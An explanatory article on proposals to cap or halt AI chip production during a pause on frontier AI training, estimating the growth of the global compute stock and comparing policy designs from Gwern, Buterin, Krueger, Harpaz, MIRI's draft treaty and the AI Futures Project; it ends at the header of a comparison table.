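# Limiting AI chip production and hardware progress during a pause on frontier AI training

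## What does limiting AI chip production during a training pause mean?

Limiting AI chip production during a training pause is a proposed policy under which governments that pause AI training would also restrict the manufacture of the chips used for it. A training pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training AI models more capable than existing ones. It restricts how companies use their chips but doesn't limit chip production. If production continues, the world will have much more computing power at the end of the pause than at the start, and training can then advance abruptly.

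In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", the most developed recent version of the idea. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it to Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026). For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models.

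An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor built for the matrix arithmetic used in AI, together with its attached memory. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common as of mid-2025, costs around $30,000 and draws about as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, units of AI computing power equal to one H100. Nvidia's older A100 counts for about 0.3, based on figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), where 5 H100s or 16 A100s provide 5,000 trillion operations per second.

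### Training and inference

Training builds a model. Over weeks or months, computers run enormous datasets through a neural network and adjust its billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the model generates an answer one fragment of text (a token) at a time. Training and inference consist largely of multiplying matrices, so the same kind of chip can do both.

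Training and inference place different demands on chips. In training, every processor has to share its results with every other before the next step can begin. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs tens of thousands of processors that communicate as one system, as Stratechery explains in *The Inference Shift* (2026). Inference has two phases. Reading the prompt takes a lot of calculation, while the speed of writing the answer depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. General-purpose graphics processors (GPUs), the type Nvidia sells, have handled both phases for most of the AI boom, although each phase leaves part of the chip idle, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job* (2026). Specialised hardware for writing answers is now arriving. Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, and AMD announced a partnership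 with Cerebras, which also makes specialised chips, in July 2026. Both companies' combined systems still use GPUs to read prompts. OpenAI, which itself buys Cerebras hardware, calls GPUs "foundational across our training and inference pipelines", as quoted in AI Central's *Cerebras* (2026).

For policy, the important property of a chip is whether it can be returned to training. A training-capable chip is an accelerator that developers can use efficiently to train new frontier models. An inference-only chip is designed to run existing models and to be impractical for training new ones. Nearly all the chips in today's large AI data centres are training-capable, whatever they are currently used for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies spend all their computing power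 on inference for outside customers. Companies would still earn money from their chips, and could use them for training again as soon as the rule lapsed.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most AI accelerators and relies on other companies to manufacture them. Its engineers lay out the circuits for a particular process node, a generation of chip manufacturing technology named in nanometres. Newer nodes have smaller numbers and pack more transistors into the same area. "Leading-edge" means the newest node in volume production.

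A factory, known as a fab, then prints the circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon about 12 inches across. In the printing step, called lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. The fab etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the cycle for each layer. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines, so fabs make the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography rather than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which weigh about 200 tons and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that DUV machines can also reach fairly advanced nodes, but with low yields, meaning many of the chips do not work.

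The fab most often belongs to TSMC of Taiwan, which cuts the finished wafer into individual processors, or dies, and discards the faulty ones. Meanwhile, a memory maker, mainly SK Hynix of South Korea, produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips that are stacked and placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one unit. For frontier accelerators, the main company at this step is again TSMC, rather than ASE, the large packaging company that PauseAI lists. TSMC's technique, CoWoS, has no current alternative at comparable scale or yield, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). After testing, the accelerators go into servers in a data centre with its own heavy power supply and cooling. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips at one such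 site, Stargate in Texas, over four to six months.

Several of these companies are chokepoint firms, meaning that world output of AI chips would stop or fall sharply if one of them refused to supply. The forum post *AI breakout time, a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* argues that where only one company can make a key component, strict oversight of that company can lock down the whole supply chain immediately. The effect would be faster at some steps than at others. Output would drop within weeks if TSMC stopped packaging accelerators. If ASML stopped shipping EUV machines, fabs could not add new ones but could keep making chips with those they already own.

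### Stock, flow and overhang

The stock of AI chips is the number in existence, and the flow is the number that factories add each year. A training pause stops one use of the stock but does not limit the flow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-year pause begins when the world has 1,000 chips, each equivalent to one H100, and that the largest training run so far used 200 of them. Factories make 500 chips in the first year, 600 in the second and 700 in the third, and each new chip is equivalent to 1 H100 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 2 in the third. This adds 500, 900 and 1,400 H100-equivalents, so if no chips wear out, the stock reaches 3,800. When the pause ends, a developer using a fifth of the stock, the same share as before, can start a training run on 760 H100-equivalents. That is nearly four times the old record, and no one will have done a training run of any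 size in between.

The extra 2,800 are the compute overhang, meaning computing power that accumulates during a pause and that developers could use for training as soon as the pause ends or breaks down. Writers also use the term in other ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody writes the software. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, reports that researchers have no shared definition, and proposes that the best one is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

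More hardware does not bring a proportional jump in capability. The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months and whose research speed rises with the square root of the computing power it spends on research. After a year's wait, the laboratory has four times the hardware. It can then repeat its original research path at the original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it still uses half, it moves about twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level a year earlier.

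Accumulating chips can also weaken a pause while it is still in force. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that have both stopped, one of them six months behind the other. If the country behind began to cheat on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it began after a year of compliance, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, because its hardware would have grown. The leader would have correspondingly less time to notice and respond. These figures come from a scenario with assumed inputs, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. The direction of the effect is more robust than the figures. In the model's equations, the catch-up time shrinks only because research capacity keeps growing with computing power, so it would stay at its original length if chip output stopped and the stock stayed level.

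Whether an overhang would matter in practice is disputed. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it speeds up later progress only if developers can catch up to roughly where they would have been, and either the restriction ends suddenly or they evade it. Developers may not catch up fully, because a very large training run goes better when a team has done one a tenth the size the year before, and a pause removes that practice. Laboratories may also lose revenue, investment and staff during a pause. AI Impacts expects partial catch-up but doesn't say how much.

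Governments could soften the jump by gradually lifting a ceiling on training, provided the agreement lasts until its planned end. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement could instead collapse, and that idle computing power would then fuel a very fast burst of AI progress. A limit on chip production is mainly insurance against that case, because developers would have less computing power available if the agreement collapsed.

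### Capping, freezing and redirecting

*If Anyone Builds It* refers to preventing "more and better" AI chips. Preventing more chips requires different measures from preventing better ones, and a proposal can adopt one set without the other.

A production cap is a limit on how many AI accelerators, or how much total AI computing power, companies may make in a period. A full halt is a cap of zero. A cap on the number of chips still lets computing power rise as each chip improves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a maximum number of chips as one rule that inspectors could check at a fab, along with a rule permitting only authorised designs and a verified shutdown of the whole plant.

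A hardware freeze is a ban on putting better chip, memory or packaging technology into production. It limits the computing power of each new chip but not the number of chips made. Because the freeze applies to production, companies could still have improved designs ready when it ends.

Redirection means switching factories to other products. Some of the plants that make accelerators also make advanced chips for phones, and *If Anyone Builds It* considers it feasible to check that a plant makes only non-AI chips. The hardwired pause is a partial redirection, from training-capable to inference-only accelerators. A complete switch to phone chips has the same effect on the overhang as a cap of zero, but it keeps the machines running and the workforce in place. This saves money but also preserves the capacity to make accelerators again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation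 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, raises the related danger that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, with years of production ahead of it. The draft would let AI chip production continue under monitoring, and its commentary treats a ban on new AI chips as the fallback if monitoring proves infeasible.

The invented example shows how far apart the results can be.

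| Measure during the three-year pause | Chips added | H100-equivalents added | Stock at the end (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 2,800 | 3,800 |
| Hardware freeze alone | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| Cap of 200 chips a year | 600 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Cap of 200 chips a year, with a freeze | 600 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Full halt, or redirection of all capacity | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

All of these measures affect only hardware. If researchers keep finding more efficient training methods during the pause, the same chips can train a stronger model when it ends. Itay Knaan Harpaz, who argues for a complete halt to new accelerators in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, accepts that such improvements could accumulate and relies on lifting the halt in small steps to deal with them.

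The original 1,000 chips also remain in every row, and they were enough to train the most capable model of their day. Governments would have to deal with them separately, and according to *The Closing Window* (2026), chips that companies have already sold and distributed are considerably harder to track than new production. Fithian thinks a register of the great majority is achievable, because goods this expensive leave records of manufacture, sale and tax deductions. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (Mint, 2026), by three of the hardwired pause's proposers, goes further and proposes phasing out the old training-capable chips once inference-only replacements are available in quantity. Until then, inspectors would have to verify that the old chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

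## How much computing power would pile up if chip production continued?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI accelerators with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most public figures on the chip stock come from the databases of Epoch, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. The stock tripled during 2025. Chips may take three to six months to enter service after a sale, so Epoch puts the operating stock at 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents.

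### The stock and the yearly additions

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 0.3 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022, 1.3 million in 2023, 5.3 million in 2024 and 9.7 million in the first three quarters of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by company, implies another 4.5 million for the last quarter. The total for 2025 is then about 14 million, roughly twice that of the previous three years combined.

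The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is still growing fast, though more slowly than in the first rush after ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth at about 2.5 times a year as of October 2026, a doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply could also hold growth back. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says chip production is limiting new data centres because additional factory capacity takes years to build.

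Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the AI computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025. Google's TPU chips made up about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

These figures are all estimates, since companies rarely publish the number of chips they sell. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025) divide Nvidia's and AMD's revenue by the likely price of each chip. For Amazon, they start from two large data centres with about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips and assume that these are around half of the total. The range of uncertainty for a single type of chip usually spans a factor of two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The unit is also rough because it ignores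 differences in memory and networking. Epoch divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one of Nvidia's B300s counts as 2.5 H100s.

No count of the full stock for the end of 2026 exists yet, but if sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they would add 35 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to 55 million. Epoch found that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would give a similar total of 52 million. It also estimates that Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times the 0.8 million shipped a year earlier.

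### How long chips last

AI chips generally work for several years, but Epoch AI says their exact lifetime is disputed and does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Including retired chips makes little difference while sales grow this fast, because chips from before 2024 amount to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of the projected stock for the end of 2026.

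How long chips last would matter a great deal in a long pause. Owners replace chips partly because they fail and partly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. If factories made no better chips, the second reason would disappear, and owners would have a strong incentive to repair old hardware and keep using it. Lifetimes observed during a boom could therefore underestimate how long chips would last in a pause.

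### The stockpile after one, three and ten years

The stock of computing power a year from now equals today's stock, minus the chips that owners retire, plus the new chips multiplied by their performance:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t - R_t + N_t \times P_t$$

Here $S$ is the stock in H100-equivalents, $R$ is retirements, $N$ is the number of new chips and $P$ is the average computing power of a new chip, measured in H100s. A production cap can limit $N$ alone or $N \times P$, while a hardware freeze limits $P$. Epoch's sales figures give $N \times P$ directly.

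The calculation below assumes that a training pause begins on 1 January 2027 with a stock of 55 million H100-equivalents, after factories added 35 million in 2026. It also assumes, without a source, that every chip lasts six years, except in the last column, where chips run indefinitely. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents. Because the starting point is a projection, only the rough size of each result is meaningful.

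| Output during the pause | Added in the first year | Stock after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 10 years, no retirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.5 times a year | 88 | 143 | 907 | 554,000 | 556,000 |
| Spending frozen, chips give 30% more per dollar each year | 46 | 101 | 235 | 1,658 | 1,994 |
| Computing power sold frozen at the 2026 level | 35 | 90 | 158 | 210 | 405 |
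| Output halved | 18 | 73 | 106 | 105 | 230 |
| Output zero | 0 | 55 | 53 | 0 | 55 |

The ten-year result for continued growth is impossible. At today's efficiency, 554 billion H100-equivalents would need more than a hundred times as much electricity as the world generates. Growth would have to slow long before then, and limits on spending might slow it sooner than limits on electricity. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and says there is no guarantee that spending will keep rising quickly after that. The second row is a better guide to a long pause without a cap. In that row, spending stays level and AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which is Epoch's estimate of the historical rate. The stock still grows thirtyfold in ten years.

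The three-year column is the most useful for policy, because three years of further growth is at least conceivable. Without any limit, the stock would grow to about 16 times its starting size. Freezing output at the 2026 level would prevent most of that increase, but the stock would still nearly triple. If output were halved, it would still almost double. The stock would grow this much because 2026 production will account for nearly two thirds of the computing power in existence at the end of that year, and each further year at the same rate would add that amount again. A cap set at the rate of the final quarter of 2026, about 45 million a year, would leave 188 million after three years, compared with 158 million under a cap at the full-year rate.

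If yearly output is capped at a fixed level, the stock of chips eventually settles at that output times a chip's lifetime. To hold the stock at 55 million H100-equivalents in the long run, governments would have to cap output at around 9 million a year, a quarter of the 2026 level. Even that cap would add about 25 million to the stock in the first three years, because few chips would be old enough to retire.

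If chip production stopped completely, the stock would stay roughly level for four years, then fall to 35 million after five years and zero after six if chips failed on schedule. In practice the decline would start later and be more gradual, so a government that wants the stock to shrink within a few years can't rely on chips wearing out.

For the same reason, a later halt would leave more computing power in the world. A halt at the end of 2025 would have left about 20 million H100-equivalents, and a halt a year later would leave 55 million. Data centres would also keep growing for some months after chip production stopped, as owners installed chips they had already bought.

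### Why the stock is larger than any possible training run

Nobody could use all of these chips to train a single model. The largest training run of known size in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, a common rough assumption, that would take 120,000 H100s (0.6% of the stock at the end of 2025) four months. Newer runs are probably larger. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips, which would equal at least 250,000 H100s if they were Nvidia Blackwell chips.

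Electricity is one reason that training runs use so little of the existing stock of chips. Around the start of 2026, the largest AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. It drew 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, but contained only 3.5% of the computing power that companies had sold. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the largest sites are growing slightly faster than the supply of new chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading machine of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. At OpenAI's present ratio of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a site of that size could run 8 million of them. Enough chips already exist to fill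 such a site several times over, but no single site has 9 gigawatts of power.

The stockpile would be hard to power. At the same ratio, three years of output at the 2026 level would add 105 million H100-equivalents and require about 115 gigawatts. AI computing currently draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Unless new chips needed much less electricity, many could spend part of the pause in warehouses. They would still count toward the stockpile, but their owners could use them only as fast as utilities connected new sites.

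Networking also limits how much of the stock a single training run can use. A run needs fast links between its processors, but the world's chips sit in many separate buildings. Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums are also hard to combine because each has its own software and connections. Developers can link distant sites with some loss of efficiency, so the largest site isn't a strict upper limit on the size of a run.

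Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The leading laboratories use far less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together they had access to about 6 million, under a third of the total that companies had sold. Companies use much of the rest to rank advertisements and social media posts or to serve other cloud customers.

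Control of chips can change quickly, though. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If training became legal again after several years, well-funded laboratories would presumably make many such deals. Having to gain control of chips and network them together would delay a very large training run, but would not limit it to the size of runs before the pause. Developers could also build bigger sites during the pause, and would have a commercial reason to do so if they expected to run more inference.

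### Are chips busy with inference a stockpile?

One reply to the overhang argument is that the new chips would not sit idle. Customers would be paying for inference on them, and a company that moved them to training would lose that revenue. Recent demand supports the claim that the chips would be used. According to Epoch AI, demand for inference has risen so fast that the hourly price of renting a GPU went up by about 30% in 2026. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that computing power will soon be in short supply for the long tasks that AI agents perform.

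A training run needs only a small part of the fleet, which the reply leaves out. If output stayed frozen for three years and the stock reached 158 million H100-equivalents, a laboratory with OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 would control nearly 14 million of them. A run on 2.5 million, ten times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would occupy less than a fifth of the laboratory's stock for a few months. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI devoted about half of its computing power to research and training in 2025, so the run would take a smaller share than that work did before the pause. The laboratory's customers might pay higher prices or wait longer for answers, but the service would continue.

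Inference is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because of better memory and better links between chips. A company could therefore serve the same customers with fewer H100-equivalents and use the rest for training. Rising demand might use up these savings, in which case switching chips from serving customers to training would cost more.

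A developer that switched chips from inference to training would lose revenue, which would deter a company more than a government in a hurry. If an international agreement broke down and states feared falling behind, they could order the switch or pay for it. Chips used for inference therefore count as part of the stockpile unless their hardware physically prevents them from being used for training.

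### What a cap leaves in place

Even a complete halt in chip production would leave the 55 million H100-equivalents that already exist. One million are enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that comparison alone is weak evidence of danger, but the existing stock could also support runs much larger than today's. If developers could assemble a tenth of it, they would have 5.5 million H100-equivalents, about 22 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a tenth of the existing chips would allow nearly two more years of growth, if developers had enough power and networking to use them together.

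Nobody knows whether a model of that size would be dangerous, because nobody has established how much computing power a dangerous system requires. That amount also falls as training methods improve. A cap on new chips may slow that improvement, because researchers need the same chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

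Estimates of how much a halt to chip production would achieve by itself are mostly guesswork. In an informal discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suspected that existing chips could already produce AI far beyond human ability in many respects, and guessed that stopping all processor production worldwide would multiply the time until such AI by only 1.3 to 3. If it would otherwise arrive in four years, it would instead arrive in about five to twelve years. The commenter gave no calculation, so the range is best read as one person's intuition.

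Another participant in the discussion ran a calculation with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. With one forecaster's assumptions, an AI able to take over all the coding at an AI company arrives in 2030. If the computing power for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, which makes the wait from that point about four times as long. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the wait lengthens only from 1.2 years to 2.2. The model is speculative, and this too was an informal exercise, but the later stop causes less delay because developers would already have most of the chips they needed by 2029.

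Both estimates assume that developers keep training on the chips they have. Halting production while also enforcing a training pause could delay dangerous systems for longer.

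## Who has proposed limiting chip production, and in what form?

Proposals to slow computing by regulating chip factories predate the current AI boom. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made one in the 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*. Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Gwern was writing about brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain in software, which some people considered dangerous. Slower hardware progress would make emulations less likely to arrive before AI written from scratch, because emulations would need enormous computing power, while AI might need less if its algorithms were clever. AI has since turned out to need enormous computing power too, and later writers apply the same reasoning to it.

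Gwern thought governments could regulate chip production because so few companies make chips. Fewer than 14 accounted for most of the world's output, and the cost of a factory had risen from $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre node, but only five could at 22 nanometres. Gwern argued that even if regulation scattered production among smaller factories, chips would become so much more expensive that progress would still slow, as the regulator intended.

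Gwern examines only whether the policy would work, not whether governments should adopt it. More expensive processors would hurt poor countries and makers of cheap devices, and slower economic growth leads to deaths. Gwern admits to having no argument strong enough to outweigh these harms.

### Quotas and temporary cuts

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes how a production cap could be administered. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines about ten ways of stopping very large training runs, including production quotas. Regulators would first define a high-performance AI chip by its computing density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark. Producing countries, such as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would then agree on quotas and divide them among their manufacturers. A company would need a licence to produce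 above a set level. A company that exceeded its quota could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software.

The paper cites two quota models. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use. The oil producers' group OPEC coordinates output for strategic and economic reasons. During a training pause, running existing AI models would be a legitimate use, and demand for it is growing fast. A quota based on the drug agency's principle might hardly reduce output, while the OPEC model would let governments set output well below demand. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not choose between the two, and they give no figure or end date. Governments would adjust the quotas as risks, demand and the existing stockpile changed.

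Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a much deeper but temporary cut in January 2025, in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*. According to Windows Central, he wanted governments to be able to switch off roughly 90–99% of the world's computing power for a year or two at a decisive moment, to give humanity more time to prepare. Governments could register AI hardware and verify its location, and manufacturers could fit industrial-scale systems with a trusted chip that can stop them from running.

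Buterin's measure would restrict the use of hardware but not its manufacture. If governments applied it at the start of 2027, between 0.55 and 5.5 million of the projected 55 million H100-equivalents would still be running. Even the lower figure is about twice the 250,000 estimated for GPT-6 Astra, so the cut alone would not prevent a record training run if one developer could assemble the remaining chips. Factories working at the 2026 rate would add 35 to 70 million during the restriction, so developers would have 90 to 125 million when it ended, roughly double the number at the start.

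Coinlive reports that one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be very hard, but said that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is hard in some way.

### Halting production or dismantling the industry

In January 2026 David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, called in USA Today for an international halt to advanced AI development. *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, AllMind's summary of the article, says he wanted companies to stop making advanced AI chips and named TSMC and ASML as the critical firms. He also wanted governments to ban or restrict building data centres and to negotiate international agreements that year. *A Radical Proposal* (2026), a news report on the article, says he considers current safety protocols insufficient.

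Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, proposed his hardware moratorium the following month. It would stop the production and sale of new AI accelerators for data-centre training clusters but let existing chips keep running. Governments would enforce it through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with chip manufacturers.

Harpaz's main argument concerns open models, which anyone can download and modify. By the estimates he cites, they trail the best private models by three to 15 months. Even if every leading laboratory made its models perfectly safe, others would soon have equally capable models and could remove the safeguards. Harpaz concludes that only a limit on hardware would restrain everyone. He also thinks governments must act soon because the economy is becoming more dependent on AI. By early 2026, seven technology companies made up 34% of the value of the S&P 500.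 One reader doubted that a halt was becoming politically harder, since public concern about wages was also rising.

The argument about open models supports a stricter policy than the one Harpaz proposes. A production halt leaves existing chips in place, so developers of open models could keep training on them. To stop those developers, governments would also have to restrict the use of the chips or remove them. The exemption for chips not intended for training clusters is also a problem, because a buyer could order accelerators for inference and later use them for training.

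In spring 2026 Krueger went further and called for governments to dismantle the supply chain, including existing advanced chips. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people above the market price to hand over unregistered chips. They might also have to watch former industry employees to make sure nobody secretly restarted production.

Krueger presents dismantling AI hardware as a way to avoid mass surveillance. He argues that if dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build every year, governments that leave the hardware in place may end up monitoring everyone who could build it, whereas governments that remove the hardware would need to watch only a small group of specialists. He adds that dismantling will become less effective as chips spread and open models improve. It's unclear how much of the industry he would close. He expects consumers to lose little besides AI, which suggests that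 factories would keep making chips for phones and laptops. But TSMC makes advanced chips for both phones and AI, so governments would have to decide which of its production lines could stay open.

### MIRI's alternative: production under monitoring

Harpaz wants to restrict factories partly because he thinks data centres, unlike chip factories, are easy to hide. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, are more optimistic about finding data centres. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they say that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. The draft lets factories keep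 making AI chips because MIRI believes inspectors could monitor most of the chips in use.

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of the largest run of known size. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors could check that nobody was using it for prohibited training. If they couldn't verify this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

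Under Article VI, a technical body would track each new chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. It would also monitor the makers of high-bandwidth memory. Any factory where such tracking was impossible or not yet in place would have to stop making AI chips until the body approved its arrangements. Just after the agreement took effect, this rule could halt a large part of world production, depending on how quickly inspectors could start work.

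The rules for selling chipmaking equipment would be stricter than those for selling chips. Member countries could normally sell AI chips to one another as long as the technical body tracked them. Selling equipment for making AI chips would require unanimous approval from the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Sales of AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members would normally be refused. Members could still trade other advanced chips, and the machines that make them, with one another without restriction.

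The difference reflects MIRI's concern that a country could build up a chip industry and then withdraw. AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many more. But much of the same equipment makes both AI chips and ordinary ones, so a member could acquire machines for phone chips without the council's approval and later try to convert the factory.

MIRI would let production continue because people could safely use the chips to run existing models and specialised systems, and because access to chips would give countries a reason to join the treaty. Notes on the version published by If Anyone Builds It give the same reasons. If monitoring fails, the fallback is a ban on all new AI chips. This would leave fewer chips to divert, but the world would lose the benefits of using the new ones, and inspectors would still have to visit factories to confirm that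 they weren't making AI chips.

Monitoring new chips does not prevent a stockpile. If production grew at its present rate, the stock would reach about 900 million H100-equivalents after three years, all legal and under inspection. The seventh paragraph of Article VI addresses this by allowing the Executive Council to limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit should permit the "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications" but prevent a stockpile that would help a country build superintelligence quickly after withdrawing. The council does not have to set a limit, so in practice a cap would depend on whether the United States and China wanted one.

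If chips last six years, only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents would need replacing in the first three years, less than 2% of what factories would make in that time at the 2026 rate. Nearly all permitted output would therefore be for "modest expansion", which the draft does not quantify. If the council allowed the stock to grow by 10% a year, the stock would reach 73 million after three years, compared with 158 million if output stayed at the 2026 level. The paragraph also refers to the production of chips, not to computing power, so better chips could raise total computing power without breaking the limit.

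The draft does prevent companies from buying replacements for old chips while keeping the old ones in storage. Broken and retired chips continue to count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, and owners may not sell the parts without permission.

MIRI accepts that its plan would leave a country that broke the agreement with a shorter route to superintelligence. The country would still have chips and factories and might advance quickly, whereas it could need a decade or more to rebuild them if governments had decommissioned both. MIRI relies on inspectors to detect a violation and on other governments to intervene in time, if necessary by disabling the chips. The choice between this plan and Krueger's depends largely on how much one trusts governments to intervene. MIRI may be too optimistic, since a pause might have to last for decades and the participating countries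 would have to keep up the inspections throughout.

### Proposals that limit only use

Some proposals restrict how companies use their chips without limiting production. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government could require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research with published results. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The group also mentions, but does not develop, the idea of limiting the supply of computing power, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry.

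A percentage limit allows more research as companies acquire more chips. OpenAI used an estimated half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, so a 5% limit would cut that use tenfold. But if the company's computing power continued to grow 2.5 times a year, after about two and a half years 5% would equal what it used before the cut.

This might not matter much for a restriction in the United States alone. The AI Futures Project expects that China would catch up within about a year if American companies stopped, and it would have regulators adjust the percentages as they measured new models. It matters more for the group's international plan, *AI 2040*, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In ten years without a cap, the stock could grow thirtyfold even if spending on chips stayed level. *AI 2040* responds to the danger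 of a stockpile with what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This threat might deter countries from breaking the agreement, but it would not stop the stockpile from growing.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, opposes restricting infrastructure in one country. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, argue that if the United States banned new data centres, companies would build them abroad, use existing ones more intensively or invest in better algorithms. Training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. They add that the ban would weaken the United States while China continued to build.

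Some of these objections also apply to a chip cap, since better algorithms and existing chips would still allow progress. But companies couldn't escape a cap at TSMC by building in another country, because TSMC supplies data centres everywhere. Leahy and Alfour still support regulating computing power, through international agreements that would also prohibit superintelligence and whose rules would take effect only once enough countries have joined.

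### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Who would impose it | Duration | Existing chips |
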